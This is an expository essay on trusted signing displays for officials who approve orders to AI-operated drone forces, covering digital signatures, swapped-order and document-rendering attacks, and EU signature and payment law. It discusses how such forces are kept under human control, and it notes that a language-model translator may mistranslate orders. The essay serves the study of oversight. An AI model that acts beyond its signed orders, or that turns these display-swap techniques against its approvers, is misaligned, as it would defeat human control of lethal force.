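# What you see is what you sign: trusted displays for approving orders to AI-operated military forces

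## Digital signatures, signing devices and orders to AI-operated forces

A digital signature is a number that a computer works out from a piece of data and a secret key. Anyone who receives the data can use the signature to check whose key made it and whether the data have changed since. Governments and companies rely on digital signatures for e-mail, money transfers and software distribution. They could also use them to approve orders to military forces whose machines plan and act with AI.

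Suppose a defence official holds a signing device about the size of a pocket calculator. Its screen reads: "Observe the river bridge, twelve drones, no weapons, end at 18:00. Approve or reject?" She presses "approve", the device signs the order, and the drones launch a minute later. Her signature would be just as valid if the device had signed a different order, say one with weapons and no end time, while the screen still showed the harmless one. This raises the questions of whether engineers can build a screen that always shows the order the drones will get and, if they can, whether pressing the button means that a person controls what the drones do.

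The official in this scene is the approver. "Order" here means the data that make the force act, not her spoken wish or a plan her staff are still debating.

### Keys, digests and signatures

The *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, sets out the rules for digital signatures in federal systems. Each signer has two mathematically linked keys. The signer makes signatures with the private key, which stays secret, and others check them with the public key. The public key can be shared freely because nobody can feasibly work out the private key from it.

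Signing an order usually starts with computing its digest, also called a hash. A hash function takes data of any length and returns a short number of fixed length, so a one-line order and a thousand-page plan have digests of the same size. If a single character of the order changes, the digest changes. NIST requires that nobody can feasibly find data to fit a digest chosen in advance, or two different pieces of data with the same digest. The second property matters a great deal for orders because if an enemy could prepare a harmless order and a lethal one with the same digest, a signature on the harmless order would also fit the lethal one.

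The signing algorithm then combines the digest with the private key. For an order $m$, a hash function $H$ and a private key $sk$, the signature is

$$\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}_{sk}(H(m)).$$

The receiver gets $m$ and $\sigma$, computes $H(m)$ afresh from the order as it arrived, and runs a check with the public key $pk$. The check returns 1 if everything fits and 0 if it doesn't:

$$\mathrm{Verify}_{pk}(H(m), \sigma) \in \{0, 1\}.$$

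If someone altered the order on the way, the fresh digest differs from the one that the approver's key signed, and the check fails. (One of the approved algorithms, EdDSA, takes in the whole message instead of a ready-made digest. The logic is the same.)

Signatures are usually required to resist forgery even by an attacker who can collect signatures on any missions he likes; he must still be unable to produce a valid one on a new mission. This informal definition comes from *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026), a design for signed missions for robots controlled by language models. The algorithms in NIST's 2023 standard should meet this requirement against today's computers. NIST does not expect them to withstand a large quantum computer, and for that case Chepuri and Srivastava point to ML-DSA, a newer standard algorithm.

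Anyone can generate a pair of keys, sign a message and claim to be the President of the United States, to use NIST's example. The signature will pass the check with the public key that the impostor supplies, so the receiver must be able to verify who owns that key. The usual solution is a certificate, in which a trusted authority names the owner of a public key and signs that statement with its own key. A drone force would need to have the approvers' public keys, or the authority's, loaded before it set out, and anyone who could change those stored keys could appoint new approvers.

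### What a valid signature proves

A successful signature check shows that a particular private key signed a particular set of bytes. If the certificate is sound and the key has been well guarded, the receiver can also conclude that, in NIST's words, "the key pair owner really signed the message", and the owner can't easily deny it afterwards.

Neither statement means that the approver read or understood the order. The signature check gives the same result whether she studied the order for an hour, glanced at it, read a different text that she mistook for the order, or lent the device and its PIN to a colleague. Nobody can later tell these cases apart by analysing the signature.

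The US military was already signing its messages in the 1990s with the Defense Message System, an e-mail network with cryptographic protection. Route Fifty's *Approval of DMS Version 2.1 means full rollout throughout DOD, manager says* (1999) quoted Ellis, one of the people fielding the system, as saying, "When the boss says take the hill, I know he said it." Ellis added that he could prove the card and the digital signature were the boss's. That is good evidence against an impostor, but it does not show whether the order displayed to the boss when he signed named the right hill.

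Chepuri and Srivastava, who work on signatures for AI systems, make the same distinction. They write that a signature does not prove a mission to be safe or correctly written, and that it gives little protection if the signed permissions are too broad. They also separate the tiny chance of a forged signature from ordinary engineering failures that the cryptography does not affect, such as software that puts the wrong object into the mission or a robot that confuses two rooms.

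*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) is about civilian software agents, but it distinguishes three terms that are useful here. Authentication confirms who someone is, authorisation determines what that person or system may do, and auditability lets others check afterwards that the records are unaltered. A signature on an order authenticates the signer and provides much of the auditability. Authorisation depends on what the order contains, and therefore on whether the approver knew what it contained.

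*HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026) proposes a signed token that travels with a task from one AI agent to the next and records who authorised the task and within what scope. Each agent adds a signed entry, so an auditor can trace the chain back to a human decision. Dalugoda writes that the protocol "provides the record, not the enforcement". Even when an order is well understood, a separate mechanism has to compare the agents' actions with the authorised scope and stop any that exceed it.

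### The host and the signing device

If the private key is stored on an ordinary computer, anyone who breaks into that computer can copy the key and sign orders for years. Careful systems therefore keep the key in a separate piece of hardware, the signing device, which makes signatures internally and never releases the key. The ordinary computer or phone that prepares the data and passes them to the device is the host. The Defense Message System already separated the key from the host. According to Route Fifty's *Defense releases DMS 3.0 for testing* (2001), each user's private key was stored on an encryption card called Fortezza, which the user unlocked with a personal identification number.

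A separate device makes the key much harder to steal, but it gives less protection against a swapped order. Suppose the official in the bridge example has a signing device without a screen, so she reads the order on her computer. An intruder who controls the computer makes it display "observe, no weapons" while sending the device the data for an armed mission. She enters her PIN, and the device signs the data it received. The drones check the signature against her public key, find it valid, and arm. Every cryptographic step has worked as intended, and the key never left the device.

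Security engineers therefore design as if an enemy controlled the host, so that nobody has to know whether the host is clean. An ordinary computer runs a huge amount of software from many suppliers, opens files from strangers and connects to a network, and its user cannot inspect all of that before each signature. A foreign intelligence service would also have an unusually strong motive to break into a computer used to sign military orders. NIST similarly warns that using a product that conforms to the signature standard does not guarantee the security of the overall system.

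With AI-operated forces there is a second reason, which applies even without an intruder. A language model may turn the official's words into the order. Chepuri and Srivastava treat such a model as an "untrusted proposal generator" that can suggest how to do a task but cannot grant itself authority. In their design, the operator signs a structured version of the mission, with fields such as object, region and time window. The original sentence stays on file as an explanation, but the structured version controls the robot. That seems the right choice, since machines act on the structured data. But a mistranslation can then do the same damage as an attack, because the approver signs an order different from the one they intended.

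The proposed remedy is to put a screen on the signing device itself and follow the rule "what you see is what you sign", under which the device shows the signer exactly what the signature covers. A screen like this, which the host cannot alter, is called a trusted display. The device must receive the whole order, because it can make a valid signature from the digest alone but would then have nothing readable to show.

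### Threshold approval

One approver can be careless or under duress, so a threshold rule requires several people to approve an order. Suppose six officials each hold a device with its own key, and a strike order needs three signatures. The drones store all six public keys. When an order arrives, they check each attached signature against that order, discard any that fail or come from a key they have already counted, and act only if signatures from three different keys remain. Neither a thief with one device nor one rogue official can authorize a strike alone, and the order can still go out if three of the six officials are asleep or out of contact.

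The three officials' signatures must all cover the same data, or they have approved different things. Some cryptographic schemes merge the approvals into one joint signature. Dalugoda uses a simpler method for cases where every named person must agree. The second person signs a token that contains the identifier of the first person's token, and a verifier checks each signature and the link between them. Each approval remains a separate record, which makes it easier to establish later who agreed to what. Requiring several signatures does not help, however, if all three officials read the same false text.

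### What counts as an AI-operated force

Here, an AI-operated force is a military unit whose machines use AI to plan and carry out a task within the orders people have given. For example, if people order the unit to watch a bridge, the machines work out where each drone goes and what to do when one drops out.

This is wider than the usual definition of an autonomous weapon. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), a paper on how soldiers and robots work together, gives the most commonly cited version, from the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09: a system that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The definition used here also covers unarmed reconnaissance swarms, which the Pentagon's does not. The paper also notes that most writers treat autonomy as a spectrum, so any border will be a bit arbitrary. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues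 for widening the official definition in a different way, to include the software that fuses sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike, as well as the drone that delivers the explosive.

The clearest confirmed example is the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, an American programme. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, opened a $100 million prize challenge for it in January 2026 with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. DIU (2026) asked for software that translates a commander's intent "from voice, text, and haptic input into machine execution". Breaking Defense (2026) described it as an AI mediator that turns plain English into detailed machine-readable commands, so that in theory one service member without special training could direct a group of vehicles. The work was still under way in November. Newsroom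 America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) relayed a Pentagon statement that the programme had advanced and that results would follow once the challenge was complete.

Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, then director of the Autonomous Warfare Group, said at the launch that the human must always have "a clear understanding of what the system is doing and why". This standard is demanding because the software is promoted as a way for the human to give orders without spelling out the details.

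Working systems of this kind also exist outside the programme. NextGen Defense, a trade publication, described Scout AI footage in which the company's Fury Orchestrator confirmed orders from a human and then sent ground vehicles into hidden positions. Drones took off from the vehicles and searched for the target. One struck it while another kept watch and wrote the report. The footage is the company's own demonstration and warrants the usual caution. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, reported on a Swedish drone that chose and hit a target using a map that people had drawn.

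The Pentagon is also creating a command for such machines, the Autonomous Warfare Command, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on 30 September 2026. Vincent obtained a memo of 30 November that sets 1 October 2027 as the date for the command's initial operational capability (*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). Congress must authorise a new combatant command, so the date could slip.

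### What armed forces do now

Signed military messages are routine. *Organizational Messaging Service*, a page from DISA, the agency that runs the Pentagon's networks, describes a service that offers signatures and encryption of a type approved by the National Security Agency, and delivery of the most urgent messages within three minutes. The messages pass between military organisations and are meant for people to read, so a duty officer can telephone to check if the text looks wrong.

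American policy sets goals for controlling AI-operated forces but does not specify how to meet them. Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, complained in a 2026 essay for West Point's Modern War Institute that the directive describes a requirement without supplying a mechanism. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 repeats the aim. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), military AI must be steerable and controllable and must preserve clear lines of accountability under the chain of command. The memorandum also ordered an update of Directive 3000.09, which CSIS notes was due within 90 days, or by early September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published it.

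Oktenli wants a check outside the AI, preferably in hardware, that blocks a high-stakes action unless authority for it arrives in time. In another essay for the Modern War Institute, he distinguishes legal authority, which only people hold, from a machine's permission state, the set of actions its software may take without fresh human input. On that view, a person with authority can use a signed order to change a machine's permissions. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes turning rules of engagement and mission plans into clauses that a legal officer reviews and a chip in the vehicle applies before each manoeuvre. Its worked example is a fictional search-and-rescue drone, and it leaves lethal weapons to a later paper.

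These proposals mostly concern the machine's end of the link, and deal much less with the official's end, where somebody reads and approves an order. The nearest match is Chepuri and Srivastava's civilian hospital scenario, in which the operator sees a delivery robot's structured mission and signs it before the robot moves. No armed force seems to have publicly described having officials sign orders to AI-operated forces on a trusted display. This is weak evidence that no such system exists, because a military that had one might well keep it secret. But on the public record the military use is only a proposal, so evidence about how it would work has to come mostly from people who sign contracts and transfer money.

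## What "what you see is what you sign" requires

People who signed contracts and expense claims on computers faced the swapped-order problem long before anyone proposed commanding drones this way. Cryptomathic's *What is WYSIWYS?* credits the company's founder, Peter Landrock, and its technical chief, Torben Pedersen, with coining the phrase "what you see is what you sign" (WYSIWYS) in 1998. Cryptomathic sells signing software built on the idea, so it has an interest in the credit, but the date fits the literature. *Dynamic content attacks on digital signatures* (Alsaid and Mitchell, 2005) cites Weber's 1998 paper *See what you sign*, on securing the computer used for signing.

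Taken literally, the slogan is false. *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS* (Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues, 2005) calls it "intrinsically wrong" because a signer never sees the bits that the signature covers. Software renders those bits as letters and pictures, and different software could render them differently. Showing the raw bits doesn't help. *What You See Is What You Sign* (Scheibelhofer, 2001) points out that even a program that displays ones and zeros must first assign a mark to each state of a bit.

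Lioy and colleagues therefore define the principle by comparing two readers. Let $F_S$ be everything the signer's system does to turn a document into a picture on the screen, and $F_V$ the same for the person who later verifies the signature. The requirement is

$$F_S(doc) \overset{sem}{\equiv} F_V(doc),$$

where the sign in the middle means "has the same meaning as". This must hold at every later verification and on any computer. The two pictures can look different. A purchase order that arrives by fax is blurrier than the original and still valid, provided that the recipient can see that it is complete and unambiguous.

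This gets harder as more steps separate the data from their meaning. In a plain text file, a short table turns each byte into a letter, but a word in a PDF passes through fonts, layout rules and perhaps a script, and someone can interfere at every step. Alsaid and Mitchell describe a 2002 demonstration in which Josang and colleagues used font substitution to give one document different meanings on different computers. The file stores each character as a number and the font supplies the shape, so a doctored font could draw a 7 where another computer draws a 1. The displayed text can also change by accident. FSFLA's *signing digital documents* (2024) discusses a quirk in PDF fonts that left text visible in most viewers but made some printers shrink it a thousandfold. Someone who read the printout and then signed the file would have signed text that was invisible on paper.

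A contract is written and read by people, but an order to an AI-operated force is carried out by machines, so three things have to go right. First, the screen has to match the bytes being signed, which fails if a hacked host displays one order and submits another. Second, the words on the screen need a single meaning. "End at 18:00" may match the bytes while the official is thinking of her own capital's time and the drones use Greenwich time. Third, that meaning has to match what the force will do. If "no weapons" comes from a setting that disables the drones' missiles but leaves their radio jammers on, the phrase is wrong about the mission even though everyone reads it the same way. This last match is the hardest to guarantee, especially when an AI settles details after the official has signed.

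### Blind signatures and non-repudiation

Blind signing means approving data that the signer cannot read, usually a bare digest. The name invites confusion with the blind signature, a privacy technique that David Chaum introduced in 1982, in which the signer is kept in the dark on purpose. A bank can use it to sign a digital coin without seeing the coin's serial number, so that it can't later trace who spent the coin. In the version based on the RSA algorithm, the bank's public key consists of two numbers, $e$ and $n$. The customer disguises the coin's number $m$ with a random number $r$ and sends the bank

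$$m' = m\,r^{e} \bmod n.$$

The bank signs this with its private number $d$, which gives $m^{d}r \bmod n$. The customer divides by $r$ to get $m^{d}$, a valid signature on a coin the bank has never seen. The bank limits its possible loss by deciding beforehand that any signature from that key is worth, say, one dollar. A defence official who signs blindly cannot limit the damage this way, because the hidden data could be any order her key can authorise.

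Non-repudiation means that a signer can't credibly deny having signed, but it doesn't ensure that she saw what she signed. If a hacked computer shows an official one order while she signs another, she will struggle to disown the signature even though she never saw the order it approves. Another Cryptomathic page, *eIDAS*, uses the term in brackets to explain the purpose of WYSIWYS, as if the two were interchangeable.

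*Digital signatures have a big problem with meaning*, a post to a cryptography mailing list, discusses a setting in some certificates labelled "non-repudiation". A merchant might replace a customer's certificate with a similar one that has this setting switched on, even though the customer had signed without it. Unlike this label, a trusted display would make a signer's later claim not to have seen what they signed much less credible.

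### A test for displays

Engineers can't easily check a device against a definition that rests on "meaning", but they can check a narrower condition. For an order $o$, let $D(o)$ be everything the device shows and let $E(o)$ be what the force would do on receiving it in given circumstances. Then for any two orders,

$$E(o_1) \neq E(o_2) \implies D(o_1) \neq D(o_2).$$

Orders that make the force do different things must look different on the screen. Two orders with the same effect may also look different, for example if one has "18:00" where the other has "6 p.m."

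The screen therefore has to show everything the signature covers. If the device leaves out the weapons setting, two orders that differ only in that setting look the same on the screen but produce different missions. The device could omit data that never affect the force, such as a file number, but someone would have to prove that they never do. Scheibelhofer's rule is simpler and safer. The viewer displays all the contents, and if it can't, it rejects the document or at least warns the user.

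The screen must also show what kind of action the official is approving. If it shows only "River bridge, twelve drones, 18:00", every detail may be correct, but she can't tell whether the order is to watch the bridge, destroy it or rehearse either one.

"What you see is what you sign" requires the signed order to be the same one shown on the screen, so the order must not change between reading and signing. Alsaid and Mitchell describe malicious code that alters a document just after the signer has viewed it. They suggest using one application for both viewing and signing, though they concede that the computer must still be trustworthy. A separate signing device can give stronger protection by copying the whole order into its own memory, then displaying and signing that copy.

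Finally, the device and the drones have to interpret the data in the same way. Suppose an order contains two entries for weapons, first "off" and then "on". If the device reads the first entry and the drones obey the last, the official sees an unarmed mission but the drones fly an armed one. This can happen without anyone altering the data, because the two programs have different rules for a case that their designers overlooked.

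This test catches only orders that the approver can't tell apart, so a device can pass it and still be useless. A device that displays only an order's digest passes for all practical purposes, because nobody can feasibly find two orders with the same digest. A device that swaps the labels "armed" and "unarmed" on every mission also passes. A separate check is needed to establish that the displayed words are readable and true.

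### How many orders fit on a screen

Small screens run into trouble with the test through arithmetic alone. Take a screen of 80 characters, each drawn from the 95 printable symbols of an English keyboard. It can show

$$95^{80} \approx 10^{158}$$

different texts. An order of 10,000 bytes, each with 256 possible values, can take

$$256^{10{,}000} \approx 10^{24{,}082}$$

forms. On average, then, some $10^{23{,}924}$ possible orders share each text. Better software can't fix this, because there aren't enough different screens to go round.

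The device can spread the order over many screens. If the 10,000 bytes are plain text with one character per byte, they fill 125 screens. Arbitrary bytes need at least 153 screens, or 250 in the usual notation for raw data, which uses two characters per byte. An official is unlikely to read even 125 screens carefully before every mission.

The alternative is to restrict the format so that far fewer orders are possible. Suppose it allows ten kinds of action, 1,000 listed places, up to 100 drones, weapons on or off, and an end time to the minute within one day. That makes 2.88 billion possible orders. Five characters would be enough to tell them all apart, which leaves 75 to make the text readable. But the drones must reject everything outside the format. If they also act on a free-text "remarks" field, the official must again either read many screens or sign what she hasn't seen.

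### Documents that change their appearance

Researchers have tested the principle most thoroughly on office documents, whose formats are among the least restricted. Kain, Smith and Asokan (2002), in *Digital Signatures and Electronic Documents*, found that a signed file often did not show the same thing every time someone opened it. One Word document read "I did not have" until the middle of the month and "I did have" from the 16th on. The signed file itself did not change, because it contained both sentences and the date condition from the start. An Excel cell showed 2,000 in the first half of the month and 20,000 in the second. An HTML e-mail displayed a picture of text from a web server, and whoever ran the server could replace the picture after the e-mail was signed.

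In the test's notation, $D$ depended on more than $o$. Kain and colleagues list the hidden inputs: the time, the viewer's computer, the viewer's actions, and files elsewhere that an attacker controls. In one of their scenarios, an expense form shows small sums to the manager who approves it and large ones to the office that pays. General-purpose signing programs, which ignore a file's contents, offered no protection. Assured Office, a product built into Word and Excel, also failed, because it checked the signature as the file opened and the content changed afterwards. One of Adobe Acrobat's two signature modes held up very well. Kain and colleagues say their work kept their university from deploying a fatally flawed system.

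PostScript, a language for describing printed pages, allows similar tricks because each file is a program. Daum and Lucks (2005), in *Hash Collisions (The Poisoned Message Attack)*, combined this with a weakness in the hash function MD5. In their story an intern, Alice, asks her boss, Caesar, to sign a letter of recommendation. He opens the file, sees the letter and signs. Alice has a second file that has the same MD5 digest but displays an order giving her access to his secret documents, so his signature is valid for both.

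MD5 works through a file block by block and updates an internal value at each step. Daum and Lucks used a method by Wang and Yu to find two different strings, $X$ and $Y$, that lead from the same starting value to the same result. It took a few hours on an ordinary PC. If the same opening $P$ comes before either string and the same text $S$ follows, the digests of the whole files are equal:

$$H(P \,\|\, X \,\|\, S) = H(P \,\|\, Y \,\|\, S).$$

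$S$ contains both the letter and the order, with an instruction to show one if the string before it is $X$ and the other if it is $Y$. In *A Note on the Practical Value*, Gebhardt, Illies and Schindler found that the same construction works for PDF, TIFF and Word 97 files.

Lucks (2005), in *Collisions for hash functions*, offered the files to a cryptography mailing list as a way to explain to "your boss or your management" why collisions matter. Rescorla (2005) disagreed in the same thread eleven days later, arguing that the attack worked mainly because the victim was signing a program he could see only through a viewer. A program with a simple "if" can show different people different content without any collision. Rescorla seems right about the deeper problem, though collisions are also a real problem. A sound hash function defeats Alice's pair of files (NIST does not approve MD5 for signatures),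 but not the Word document with the date condition. Caesar's file already contained the text of the order, so a viewer that displayed everything would have exposed Alice.

Popescu (2012), in *Hiding Malicious Content in PDF Documents*, built a file that shows one thing when opened as a PDF and another when opened as a TIFF image. The victim signs the file as a PDF, then the attacker changes its extension so that it opens as the image. The signature stays valid because the file's bytes haven't changed. Alsaid and Mitchell had already recommended signing the file name together with the contents, which would block this attack.

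### Signed PDFs

People use PDF for contracts, but its built-in signature system has fared badly. The signature sits inside the file it signs, so the software leaves a gap for it and signs the bytes on either side. Zumbiehl (2010), in *Collisions in PDF Signatures*, noticed that two files with the gap in different places can have identical signed bytes. The same signature then fits both files, but its position shifts the rest of the file, so the index at the end points to different contents and the two files look different. His examples didn't work the same way in every viewer, which he took as further evidence that the specification was lacking.

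In a larger test, Mladenov, Mainka and colleagues at Ruhr University Bochum (2019, *1 Trillion Dollar Refund*) altered signed PDFs and fooled 21 of 22 desktop viewers and six of eight online checking services. The attacker needed only a signed file, such as an Amazon invoice, and no key. One attack removed or changed information needed to check the signature, and some viewers still reported it as valid. Another added new content through PDF's ordinary update feature. A third moved the signed part elsewhere in the file and put new content in its place. The group thinks the attacks probably worked because there was no standard procedure for verifying a PDF signature, so every viewer did it differently.

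*Shadow Attacks* (Mainka, Mladenov and Rohlmann, 2021) reports that the vendors fixed these flaws, but that 16 of 29 viewers were vulnerable to a different attack. This time the attacker prepares the document before anyone signs it. He might cover a paragraph with a picture, obtain the signature and then append a harmless-looking change that removes the picture. Every step complies with the PDF standard, which makes the attack hard to block. *Breaking the Specification* (Rohlmann, Mladenov and colleagues, 2021) tested certified PDFs, whose authors can allow others to add comments or further signatures. An added comment could cover the original text unnoticed in 15 of 26 viewers, and an added signature could do so in eight. Only two viewers resisted every variant tested.

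The repairs were uneven. *Security Evaluation* (2021), the group's list, shows that Adobe, Foxit and LibreOffice fixed both the hidden-content and the certification flaws. As of October 2020, the makers of four other products had not replied about the hidden-content attacks despite several attempts to reach them. The root of the problem is in the PDF standard, and Rohlmann and colleagues joined the work on its next version. Mainka and colleagues found that PDF viewers now warn about scripts and outside files that change the content, so the simple tricks of 2002 no longer work silently. The group's viewer tests end in 2021 and don't cover current versions. *TrustPaper for forged PDF with Issuer Fingerprints* (2026) still cites this research when it cautions that a valid signature does not make the displayed content trustworthy.

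### Restricted formats

Using a format in which these tricks are impossible to write is a more promising way to secure a military order than patching viewers one at a time. Scheibelhofer proposed this for XML, which can hold pure content, such as "buyer" and "price", without fonts or colours. A separate file, the stylesheet, determines how the content looks. In his example, a ministry defines what a sales contract may contain and signs a stylesheet for it. Anyone can then write a contract, but even its author can't control its appearance and so can't hide a clause in white text on a white background.

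His viewer checks that the document is of a known type, that a trusted stylesheet fits both the type and the screen, and that the screen has the necessary characters. It can also check whether the user reads the language. If it can't display everything, it should refuse or at least warn.

This takes a lot of upkeep, because each pair of document type and device needs its own stylesheet. Twenty kinds of order on five models of device would need a hundred stylesheets, and someone would have to confirm that they all convey the same meaning. Whoever signs the stylesheets also gains power over what every approver reads. Alsaid and Mitchell warn that changeable content can survive conversion to XML. They also quote the XML signature standard's advice to sign any outside stylesheet as well, because otherwise someone could change the stylesheet, and so the result, without invalidating the signature.

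*Robust WYSIWYS* (Josang and Alfayyadh, 2008) proposed a simpler method still, which applies directly only to plain text in ASCII, the basic English character set. Anything more elaborate requires a specially defined layout language. An order in plain ASCII could not include maps or images. Ukrainian or Arabic place names would have to be written in Latin letters, which might give two villages the same spelling.

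Another approach is to sign a picture of the document. Alsaid and Mitchell describe a commercial product that converts the document to an image file, shows it to the user and signs the image. They thought this worked well, though it made files larger and was less flexible. But the approach suits drones badly because they need data. Some program would have to turn the picture back into commands, which the official's signature wouldn't cover.

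Kain and colleagues had found so many surprising features in document formats that they would hesitate to certify any format as free of changing content. They also wondered whether office workers would accept such plain documents. An armed force is in a better position on both counts, since it can design a small format from scratch and have its drones reject everything else. But the official then can't order anything the designers didn't foresee. For example, if the format has no field for keeping drones away from a school while children are outside, she can't put that instruction in the order.

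## What the law demands of signing devices

European lawmakers wrote rules for signing devices within two years of Landrock and Pedersen coining their phrase. The European Union's *Directive 1999/93/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (1999) treated an electronic signature as equal to a handwritten one if it had a qualified certificate and was made with a "secure signature-creation device". Annex III listed the requirements for such devices.

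### A ban on hiding the document

Most of Annex III protects the key. Point 1(a) requires that the key practically occur only once, so that no two signers have the same one, and that it stay reasonably secret. Point 1(b) requires reasonable assurance that nobody can derive the key, and protection against forgery with current technology. Under point 1(c), the rightful signer must be able to prevent others from using the key, for example with a PIN.

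Only point 2 concerns the document. The device must not alter the data to be signed or "prevent such data from being ..." to the signer beforehand. A smart card without a screen, which receives a digest and returns a signature, complies because it leaves the data alone and can't stop the computer from showing it. The card still complies when a hacked computer substitutes a different order. The annex doesn't require the device to show the order, or the official to look at it, let alone understand it.

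The clause doesn't specify whose screen should show the document, which is still on the host when a device accepts only digests. Someone could still argue that such a device "prevents" presentation, since it could never show the document itself. According to recital 15 of the directive, however, Annex III "does not cover the entire system environment" in which the device operates. The computer that displays the document belongs to that environment. Annex IV was more explicit about the receiving end, but it only recommended that the person checking a signature be able to establish what the signed data contain.

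The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 910/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), known as eIDAS, replaced the directive on 1 July 2016. Annex II of eIDAS divides the protection of the key into four clauses and repeats the directive's sentence about the document almost word for word. Amendments in 2024 rewrote large parts of the regulation but did not change that sentence. The current rule therefore still forbids a device to hide the document but does not require the device to show it.

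Supervision of the devices has become stricter. A certification now lasts at most five years, with a vulnerability assessment every two years. The certifying body must cancel it if the maker doesn't fix a known flaw. Devices approved under the old directive keep their status until 21 May 2027.

### Sole control and remote signing

Both laws also require the signer to have "sole control". The 1999 law applies this to the means of signing, which suggests a card she carries. Under eIDAS, she must instead control the use of the key "with a high level of confidence". She no longer has to hold the key herself, provided that only she can use it.

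This wording allows remote signing. A provider keeps the key in protected hardware in a data centre. The signer logs in, looks at the document on her own phone or computer and approves it, and the provider's hardware makes the signature. Annex II originally had two more points on this, which appear in *Requirements for qualified electronic signature creation devices*. Only a qualified provider could manage a signer's key, and it could copy the key only for back-up. The 2024 amendments moved these rules into Articles 29 and 29a and added that the provider may act only at the signer's request. Back-up copies need the same protection as the original, and the provider may keep no more of them than continuity of service requires. By contrast, a recital in the 1999 directive stated that storing and copying keys could threaten the legal validity of signatures.

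With remote signing, a signer who loses her phone doesn't lose her key, and a specialist firm probably guards its hardware better than most signers would. But remote signing separates the screen from the hardware that signs. Suppose the official approves orders on a tablet while a server in the ministry's data centre holds her key. The server can't check what the tablet displayed. The provider can tie each approval to the digest of one order, which stops an attacker from reusing her approval for another, but this doesn't stop a hacked tablet from swapping the order beforehand.

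When an official's signing key is kept on a server, her sole control of it also depends on the login system and the people who run the server. Under a threshold rule, such as the three-of-six rule for strikes, an insider who can get round the login checks might produce all three signatures if the six keys are in one data centre. Stealing devices from three officials would be much harder.

### Secure viewers in Germany and Austria

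A directive takes effect through national laws, and some countries required more than the minimum. Germany's first signature ordinance, from 1997, already covered the components that display a document as well as those that hold the key. The display components had to let signers see clearly which data the signature would cover and, "as needed", what the data contained. They had to announce each signature beforehand and make it only when the signer initiated it. Users also had to be able to notice any change that affected the components' security. Software that meets requirements like these is often called a secure viewer.

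A new German act of 2001 kept the approach and gave display components their own legal category, "signature application components". But it said only that signers should use suitable components or take other suitable precautions. Its phrase "as needed" also let signers decide whether to look at the contents at all.

Austria's Signature Act likewise required technology that let signers view the data before they triggered a signature. It was less clear what this meant for home computers. In January 2000 the Telekom-Control-Kommission (2000), which supervised electronic signatures in Austria, opened a consultation because people kept asking which security measures users could or had to take on their own devices. The act referred to the "state of the art" in security, so the regulator tried to determine what that was. In 2005 Austria narrowed the requirement by treating the display of the data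 and the entry of the PIN as events in the surrounding system, separate from the creation of the signature.

Austria's act ended in mid-2016, when eIDAS began to apply, and Germany's in July 2017. The acts that replaced them do not appear to require a secure viewer. eIDAS applies directly in every member state and lets compliant devices circulate freely, so member states have less room to add their own requirements. The viewers usually ran on the host computer, so an intruder there could tamper with them too.

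European technical standards similarly separate signing from showing. *prEN 14169-3* (2012), a draft from the European standards body CEN, is a protection profile. Laboratories use such a profile, which lists security requirements, to test one type of product. In this case the product is only the signing device, which is assessed against Annex III. The final version, CEN's *Protection profiles for secure signature creation device*, covers devices that import their key. Member states could presume that a device built to a recognised profile complied with the directive.

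A separate program, the signature creation application, shows the signer the document and sends the device the data or digest to sign. The profiles treat this program as part of the device's environment and assume it is trustworthy, so a laboratory can certify a device without testing whether the signer saw the right document. This is a sensible way to divide the testing, but a defence ministry that bought certified devices would still need assurance that the application showed the right document.

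### Two fields instead of a document

European payment law protects far less data than signature law, but it requires that the payer know what those data are. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) governs how people in the EU approve electronic payments. The payer identifies herself with at least two elements, such as a password she knows and a phone she holds, and this produces an authentication code that the bank accepts only once. For remote payments, a rule called dynamic linking adds four conditions:

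- The bank must make the payer aware of the amount and the payee.
- The code must be specific to both.
- The code that the bank accepts must match the amount and payee to which she originally agreed.
- Any change to either must invalidate the code.

The regulation doesn't prescribe a technology, and in its recitals the European Union (2018) names digital signatures as one option. In a simple design, the payer's device and the bank share a secret key $k$. The device computes the code $c$ from the amount $a$, the payee $p$ and a number $n$ that never repeats:

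$$c = F_k(a, p, n).$$

The bank repeats the calculation for the payment it is about to make. If malware replaced the landlord's account with a thief's before the order reached the bank, the bank gets a different result and refuses the payment.

The code would not help if the malware also controlled the payer's screen, because she would approve the thief's account while reading the landlord's. The European Commission therefore requires banks to protect the authenticity and integrity of the information the payer sees at every stage of the process. If one phone handles the whole process, the bank must also use separate secure environments inside it and check that nobody has altered the device or its software. The eIDAS rules for signing devices contain no duty to protect the authenticity and integrity of what the signer sees.

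A rule like this is much easier to keep for two fields than for a whole document. An IBAN, the international form of an account number, has at most 34 characters, so it fits on a small screen together with the amount. Neither field contains fonts, scripts or stylesheets. Most importantly, the two fields determine almost everything the bank will do, which is to move that sum to that account. Lawmakers could leave the reference line out of the rule because changing it does so little. A landlord may credit the rent to the wrong month, but he still gets the money. A contract can't be reduced to a few fields in this way, because a ruinous clause could be on any page.

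Even in payments, the duty to inform the payer weakens as the content grows. A company may pay thousands of suppliers in one batch. *Dynamic Linking for batch payments*, an answer from the European Banking Authority (EBA) to the Central Bank of Malta, states that the authentication code must depend on every payee in the batch, and that changing, adding or deleting a single IBAN must invalidate it. But the EBA's *Dynamic linking for batch transactions* states only that the payer should be able to check the list of payees if she wishes, so she doesn't have to read it before approving the batch.

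The wording for batches also leaves a gap. The code must be specific to the total amount and the payees, but the regulation doesn't mention each payee's share. Suppose a batch pays €9,000 to a supplier and €1,000 to a cleaner, and an attacker swaps the two sums. The total and the list of payees stay the same, so a code tied only to those would still be valid. A bank can prevent this by computing the code from the entire file.

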